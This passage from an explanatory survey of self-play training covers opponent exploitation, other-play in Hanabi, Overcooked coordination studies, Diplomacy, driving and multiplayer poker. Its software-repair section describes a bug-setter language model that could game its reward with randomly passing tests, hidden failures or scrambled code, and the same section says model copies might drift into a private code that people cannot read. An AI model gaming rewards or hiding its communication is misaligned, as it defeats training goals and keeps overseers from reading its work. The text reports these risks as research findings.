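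Safe exploitation is harder in large games because nobody has an exact equilibrium to start from. Jeary and Turrini (2023) note in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* that researchers had applied it successfully to small games, where they usually know the equilibrium in advance. For no-limit hold'em, programs have only the exploitable approximations described earlier.

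### Mistaken models and feigned weakness

The main argument for staying with an equilibrium is that opponent models are often wrong. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who chooses uniformly at random will still throw some gesture at least 20 times in 40 games about 6% of the time. In limit hold'em, confirming that one player is better than another by 0.01 small bets per hand typically takes over a million hands, according to Johanson and colleagues, and human matches are usually much shorter.

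Small errors in the model of the opponent can also greatly reduce winnings. S1239 and S1399 came from the same algorithm and the same simplified game, and differed only in how long the algorithm had run. Yet the best response to S1399 won 30% less from S1239 than the best response to S1239 did. In the same comparison, the restricted response to S1399 won only about 5% less.

Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, judges the effectiveness of opponent modelling in these games so far to be "quite limited". He shows that existing methods may never converge to the opponent's true strategy, even if it stays fixed and the player can observe it forever. He proposes an algorithm that does converge, provided the observations are enough to tell possible strategies apart and play keeps reaching the relevant decisions. The guarantee does not cover an opponent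 who changes strategy.

An opponent may also make mistakes on purpose. Suppose the opponent throws rock half the time for 40 games while the player sticks to equal thirds and collects data. The opponent loses nothing on average, because equal thirds breaks even against any strategy. If the player then switches to paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins a point per game until the player notices. Sandholm has called this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. It is less serious when the opponent has to lose many points to make the deception convincing, since the player gains those points before being exploited.

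*Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes equilibrium strategies as overly conservative against weak opponents, but warns that best responses to an estimated model of the opponent lack safety guarantees. It tries to balance the two approaches by searching for a better strategy during the game. *Safe and Robust Subgame Exploitation in Imperfect Information Games* (Ge, Xu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual safety standard is too strict for large games, where even a program that doesn't try to exploit its opponents is exploitable. It requires only that adapting to an opponent not make the program more exploitable.

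## What happens when self-play agents meet human partners or several other players?

An opponent's mistakes cannot push an equilibrium player below the value of a two-player zero-sum game, but a partner's mistakes in a cooperative game lower both players' scores. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah et al., 2019) illustrates this with two small games in which a program moves first and a person replies. In the zero-sum game, the program chooses a move that guarantees it at least 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person replies badly. In the game with shared payoffs, it chooses the move that leads to 8 points after the best reply, but when the person replies badly, both get 1, the worst result in the game.

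A self-play agent can fail to coordinate even with a partner who makes no mistakes, because a game with shared interests may have several incompatible equilibria, such as everyone driving on the left or everyone driving on the right. Copies that train together settle on the same convention, but nothing in the training ensures that anyone else follows it.

### Other-play

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with a simple game. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers without communicating, and they score only if they choose the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point each and the tenth is worth 0.9, but the levers are otherwise identical.

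Suppose two players score only when they choose the same lever, and nine levers are worth 1 point while a tenth is worth 0.9. A program trained by self-play learns to choose one of the nine better levers and scores 1 with its own copy. Two programs from separate training runs will choose the same lever only one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. They would score 0.9 if both chose the tenth lever, but self-play never leads to that choice because a program scores more with its own copy on any of the other nine.

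Other-play changes the training objective to fix this. Let J(π₁, π₂) be the expected score when the partners use strategies π₁ and π₂. Self-play looks for the pair that maximizes J. Other-play instead maximizes

average over φ of J(π₁, φ(π₂))

where each φ is a relabelling that leaves the rules of the game unchanged, such as swapping two of the 1-point levers. After a random relabelling, a partner who always pulls lever 3 is equally likely to pull any of the nine, so "always lever 3" scores only 1/9. No relabelling can move the 0.9 lever, because its payoff sets it apart, so pulling it scores 0.9. Hu and his co-authors proved that if one designer uses other-play, a second designer building the partner can do no better than to use it too. The proof assumes that the two designers share no labels or customs. People often do share them, and two people facing numbered levers might both think of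 number 1.

### Cross-play in Hanabi

Hu and his co-authors then tried other-play on Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see each other's cards but not their own. The players use a limited number of hints to tell each other the colour or rank of cards. They try to play the cards in each of five colours in order from 1 to 5, for a maximum of 25 points. The game ends early if they make three wrong plays.

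During training, other-play shuffles the colours separately for each player, so one player's red may be the other's blue. Partners can no longer agree that a red hint means "play your first card", but they can still use a hint for what it literally reveals.

The researchers trained 12 agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds. To measure cross-play, the score when agents from separate training runs play together, they ran 10,000 games for each pair. Two of the methods also trained the agent to predict whether each of its own cards was safe to play or discard.

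| Training method | Score with own training partner | Cross-play score |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| Self-play with other-play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| Self-play with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| Self-play with both | 24.06 | 22.07 |

All four methods looked equally good when agents played with their own training partners. In cross-play, the plain self-play agents nearly always failed. In one pairing, an agent hinted a certain colour to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Card prediction helped even without other-play, probably because it encouraged agents to rely on what they knew about their cards.

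Other-play does not remove every private convention. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", a rule that still works when the colours are shuffled. Other-play also requires designers to know a game's symmetries in advance.

Twenty members of a board game club, who knew Hanabi but were not experts, each played one game with an other-play bot and one with a self-play bot. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot. They made three wrong plays in 45% of games with the other-play bot and 85% of games with the self-play bot. Over the same 20 decks, the other-play bot did better on 15, worse on 3 and equally well on 2. The difference is clear for a small study, but other-play may not account for all of it, because the self-play bot came from an earlier project.

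That self-play bot had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in their random seed. Success with partners from nearly identical training runs is therefore weak evidence that an agent will coordinate well with people. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how coordination methods respond to differences in implementation.

### Cooking with people 

Carroll and colleagues tested self-play agents in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, then plate and deliver it for a shared 20 points. Each game takes place in one of five kitchens and lasts 400 time steps.

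The researchers recorded 12 to 17 games played by pairs of people in each kitchen. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate network on each half to imitate the players. One network served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human during testing.

Agents trained by self-play, or in a population of three, scored very well when paired with themselves. When paired with the stand-in human, they struggled to match even a simple imitator. An agent trained alongside the imitator did better than both. An agent trained with the stand-in scored well with it, so the stand-in's weakness as a cook does not explain the gap.

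The researchers then recruited 60 people online and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The agent trained with the imitator did better than the others in three kitchens and about as well as the best of them in the other two. Its overall advantage was statistically significant after the researchers excluded 41 games, including some in which people mainly got in the agent's way to see what would happen. With those games included, its advantage over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

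In one kitchen, the self-play agent had learned to use only one of two pots, so it waited beside that pot while its human partner filled the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents acted as if everyone would walk in one direction and kept colliding with people until they gave way. People learned to work around such habits, which may be why the gap was smaller with real people than with the stand-in.

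Self-play was still useful as preparation. In four kitchens, training started with self-play and gradually introduced the imitator, because agents that trained with a competent imitator from the start often let it do the work.

The imitator may also have helped simply by being erratic, which exposed the agent to more situations. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely but did not rule it out. Other researchers have since tried to provide variety deliberately. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes three ways to do so:

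- Fictitious co-play trains an agent with partners from several self-play runs, including half-trained copies that play less skilfully.
- CoMeDi trains partners to score badly with one another, so that they develop different conventions, and adds a rule to stop them from sabotaging games with strangers.
- The paper's own method, GAMMA, trains a model that generates new partners, and can learn from simulated agents, human recordings or both.

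*Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) combines generated partners with adversarial training. Both papers include tests with real people, which are important because imitators cover only part of human behaviour. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) compared how players divided the cooking and delivery, and found that some human games divided them in ways the imitators did not.

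### The ultimatum game

Players' interests can also be partly shared and partly opposed. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide $10, offering the other at least $1 in whole dollars. If the other player accepts, they split the money as proposed. If not, both get nothing.

In the ultimatum game, the responder should accept any offer, because $1 is better than nothing, so the proposer should offer $1. This is the subgame-perfect equilibrium, found by working backwards, but people often reject such offers. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difference to fairness and ego.

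Suppose people playing a $10 ultimatum game accept $1 offers 20% of the time and $4 offers 90% of the time. Offering $1 then earns the proposer an average of $1.80, while offering $4 earns $5.40. A responder who rejects an offer out of pride leaves both players with nothing, whereas in a two-player zero-sum game the responder's loss would be the proposer's gain.

The game also has Nash equilibria with larger offers. If the responder refuses anything below $4, the proposer does best to offer $4, and the responder loses nothing by refusing lower offers because none arrive. Self-play could settle on such a threshold, but its value would depend on the training run rather than on what people consider fair.

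### Diplomacy

Diplomacy combines these problems in a game for seven players. They compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and a player who controls 18 wins. Everyone writes orders in secret, and the orders take effect simultaneously. Units can support other players' units, so players usually need allies even though only one can win outright. In the "no-press" version, players cannot send messages and have to signal their intentions through their moves.

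Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, trained a program called DORA by self-play without human data. It became superhuman in a two-player version of Diplomacy with the same map and rules. In the seven-player game, a program trained on human games did extremely poorly when it played with six copies of DORA, but DORA underperformed when one copy played with six of those programs. They concluded that self-play had probably reached an equilibrium incompatible with human play.

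This is good evidence that the number of players matters, because DORA succeeded at the two-player version of the same game. Although the seven players' scores always add up to the same total, some can gain by cooperating against the others.

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, changed what each player tries to maximize to

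uᵢ(πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) − λ KL(πᵢ, τᵢ)

Here uᵢ is player i's expected score, πᵢ is that player's strategy, and π₋ᵢ stands for the other players' strategies. The strategy τᵢ comes from a network trained to imitate human games. KL measures how far one strategy is from another, so the second term penalizes a player for departing from human play, especially for making moves that people almost never make. The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

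The penalty has the same form as the magnet in magnetic mirror descent. Designers weaken the magnet during training so that the players can reach an equilibrium, but they keep the penalty in place so that self-play stays near the conventions that people use.

If the values of the moves stay fixed, the best strategy under this objective chooses each move a with probability proportional to τ(a) × e^(Q(a)/λ), where Q(a) is the move's expected score. Suppose people choose move A 90% of the time and move B 10%, but B has an expected score 0.05 higher. With λ = 0.1, the player chooses B about 15% of the time. With λ = 0.01, it chooses B about 94% of the time. A player with a large λ therefore imitates people, and reducing λ makes it more likely to depart from human habits when another move has a higher expected score.

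The resulting program, Diplodocus, uses both. When it plans a move, it treats the other players as a mixture of types with different values of λ, some close to human play and some more ambitious. It then usually chooses its own move with a very small λ, so it plays strongly while still expecting others to behave somewhat like people.

Sixty-two people took part in a tournament of 200 games, each with one program and six humans. Each program played 50 games. An average player would score one seventh, or about 14%.

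| Program | Training | Average score (± one standard error) | Rank among 43 regular participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% ± 4% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a wider range of λ | 26% ± 4% | 3 |
| BRBot | Approximate best response to the human imitator | 23% ± 4% | 6 |
| DORA | Self-play without human data | 13% ± 3% | 32 |

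The gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA is nearly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to luck. The gap between the Diplodocus programs and BRBot is too small to show which is better, and the researchers do not claim to have shown that Diplodocus beats the best humans.

A program that started from human play and then switched to ordinary self-play scored only 15% in a mixed population of programs, compared with 13% for DORA and 28–29% for the two versions of Diplodocus. Its predictions of human moves became less accurate as self-play continued.

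### Self-play for software and language

Wei and colleagues used self-play to train a language model to repair software. One copy of the model inserts a bug into a program and supplies tests that define a successful repair. Another copy tries to fix it. The bug-fixer's reward is +1 if all the tests pass and −1 otherwise. The bug-setter is supposed to find problems of useful difficulty, so its reward depends on the fraction s of repair attempts that succeed:

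- −1 if the bug fails basic validity checks,
- −0.8 if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails,
- 1 − 1.8s otherwise.

This is not a zero-sum game, because the bug-setter also loses if the problem is impossible. The bug-setter does best when attempts succeed rarely enough to earn it a high reward but often enough that at least one will probably succeed. With eight attempts per bug, the best success rate is roughly 20–25%. At 5%, all eight attempts would fail about two thirds of the time.

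A sufficiently capable bug-setter could achieve the ideal rate with problems that teach the bug-fixer nothing. It could write a test that passes at random a quarter of the time, whatever the other copy does. If the designers required consistent tests, it could make the result depend on an arbitrary calculation from the text of the repaired code. If they fixed the tests, it could hide random failures in the program and scramble the code until nobody could find them.

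Wei and colleagues call this a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the other player does. They add that the version with scrambled code does not strictly qualify, because the bug-fixer could still make matters worse. A bug-setter with a less devious strategy could stop progress by concentrating on one skill, for example by making multiplication problems longer and longer as its partner improved.

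These arguments concern what unlimited training could produce. In the experiment, 150 training steps raised the model's scores on two sets of software problems by 10.4 and 7.8 percentage points, and self-play did better than training on problems with human-written descriptions. A milder version of the difficulty did appear when the instructions simply asked for bugs, as the model tended to make trivial one-line changes. The researchers recommend basing problems on varied real code and stopping self-play before the bug-setter learns to exploit its reward. In chess, by contrast, designers want self-play to explore the rules more deeply.

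They also argue that two copies of a model that only need to understand each other have no reason to keep using ordinary English, even if they start with it, because a private code may be shorter and work just as well. They did not test this, but the Diplomacy program that started from human data and then drifted away from human play provides some support. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the bug-fixer tests instead of written descriptions, and they advise against using self-play to improve a model's natural language unless the model keeps learning from current human language.

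### Driving without human examples

Self-play without human data sometimes produces behaviour that is compatible with human behaviour. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained a driving system called Gigaflow this way in simulation. According to *SHRED* (2026), Gigaflow used one policy for vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, with different settings to produce variety. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) credits the project with showing that robust and naturalistic driving can emerge from self-play.

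Driving is probably easier than Hanabi in this respect because the designers can supply many of the conventions. A map shows which way each lane runs, and rewards can penalize collisions and running red lights. But drivers still have to judge how others will behave. *SPACeR* (2025) says that large-scale self-play can produce robust driving policies, but that divergence from human behaviour is one of the main obstacles to using them on real roads.

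*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) describes driving policies based on Gigaflow's ideas and trained on a map of Tartu, Estonia. They negotiated intersections without collisions in specially constructed scenarios and almost always turned from the correct lane. But they did worse than Gigaflow on standard tests, disregarded stop signs, and relied too much on other vehicles to cooperate. A policy that trains with copies of itself can learn to depend on them giving way, much as the Overcooked agents did.

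*Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compared self-play with and without recordings of human driving. Without the recordings, at-fault collision rates in its two test settings fell from 43% and 46% to 4% and 5% as the number of training maps rose from 10 to 50,000. With 100 maps, adding 30 minutes of human driving reduced the rates from 29% and 30% to 17% and 18%. Adding three hours helped less, with rates of 22% and 24%. So a little human data can help when maps are scarce, but training on many more maps greatly reduces collisions without it. An agent that avoids at-fault collisions may still drive in ways that people find unpredictable.

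### Poker with more than two players

Pluribus, which Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm described in 2019, beat professionals at six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It learned by self-play with a regret-minimizing method, although the minimax theorem's guarantee doesn't extend to six-player games. MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, looked for a property of the game that might explain why self-play worked.

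They define a strategy's vulnerability as the most a player can lose, compared with its result in training, when other players replace its training partners:

vulnerability = uᵢ(s) − min over s′₋ᵢ of uᵢ(sᵢ, s′₋ᵢ)

Here s contains every player's strategy from training, and s′₋ᵢ contains the new players' strategies. The paper shows that vulnerability is low if a game meets two conditions.

One condition is that the game nearly splits into separate two-player games, meaning that each player's payoff is close to the sum of their payoffs from two-player constant-sum games, one against each opponent. In a constant-sum game, the two payoffs always add up to the same number, so zero-sum games are a special case. Let δ be the largest error in any player's payoff when this sum replaces the real payoff. If δ is small, the players' average strategies from self-play are also close to an equilibrium. This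 is not generally true in games with more than two players.

This is not enough by itself. Suppose players 1 and 2 can each attack the other or attack player 0, who can relax or defend. An attack on player 0 takes 1 point from them if they relax and nothing if they defend. If player 1 attacks player 2 while player 2 is attacking player 0, player 1 takes 1 point from player 2, and vice versa.

In one equilibrium, players 1 and 2 attack each other while player 0 relaxes, and everyone gets 0. If player 1 alone switches to attacking player 0, player 1 wins a point from player 0 but loses one to player 2. But if players 1 and 2 both switch at once, player 0 loses 2 points, so player 0's strategy was safe only because the other two were attacking each other.

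The other condition, subgame stability, excludes this. It requires that at an equilibrium of the whole game, each pair of players' strategies is also close to an equilibrium of the two-player game between them. Let γ be the most that any player could gain by switching strategy in one of these two-player games. In the example, γ is 1, because player 1 would gain a point by attacking if player 0 were the only opponent.

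With n players, MacQueen and Wright prove that vulnerability is at most

(n − 1)γ + 2δ

A player can lose up to γ in each of the n − 1 pairings, and the error δ can count twice, once in the training result and once in the new result. In the example, δ is 0 and the bound is 2, which equals player 0's loss.

They tested the idea on three-player Leduc poker, using strategies from separate runs of a version of counterfactual regret minimization. Near those strategies, δ averaged 0.009 and γ averaged 0.004, which gives a bound of about 0.026 on the loss. When they mixed players from different runs, the largest loss they found was about 0.01. Both δ and γ were much larger in a toy version of Hanabi, where self-play strategies are highly vulnerable.

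This makes it plausible that Pluribus succeeded for the same reason, but MacQueen and Wright offer that only as a conjecture, since multiplayer no-limit hold'em is too large for them to check. The Leduc result also covers only opponents who learned with the same algorithm, while Pluribus faced people. They conjecture that good players, whether human or trained by self-play, keep to a part of the game that nearly splits into two-player contests. Players who formed alliances could leave that part of the game. Poker forbids alliances, but they are almost essential to winning in Diplomacy.
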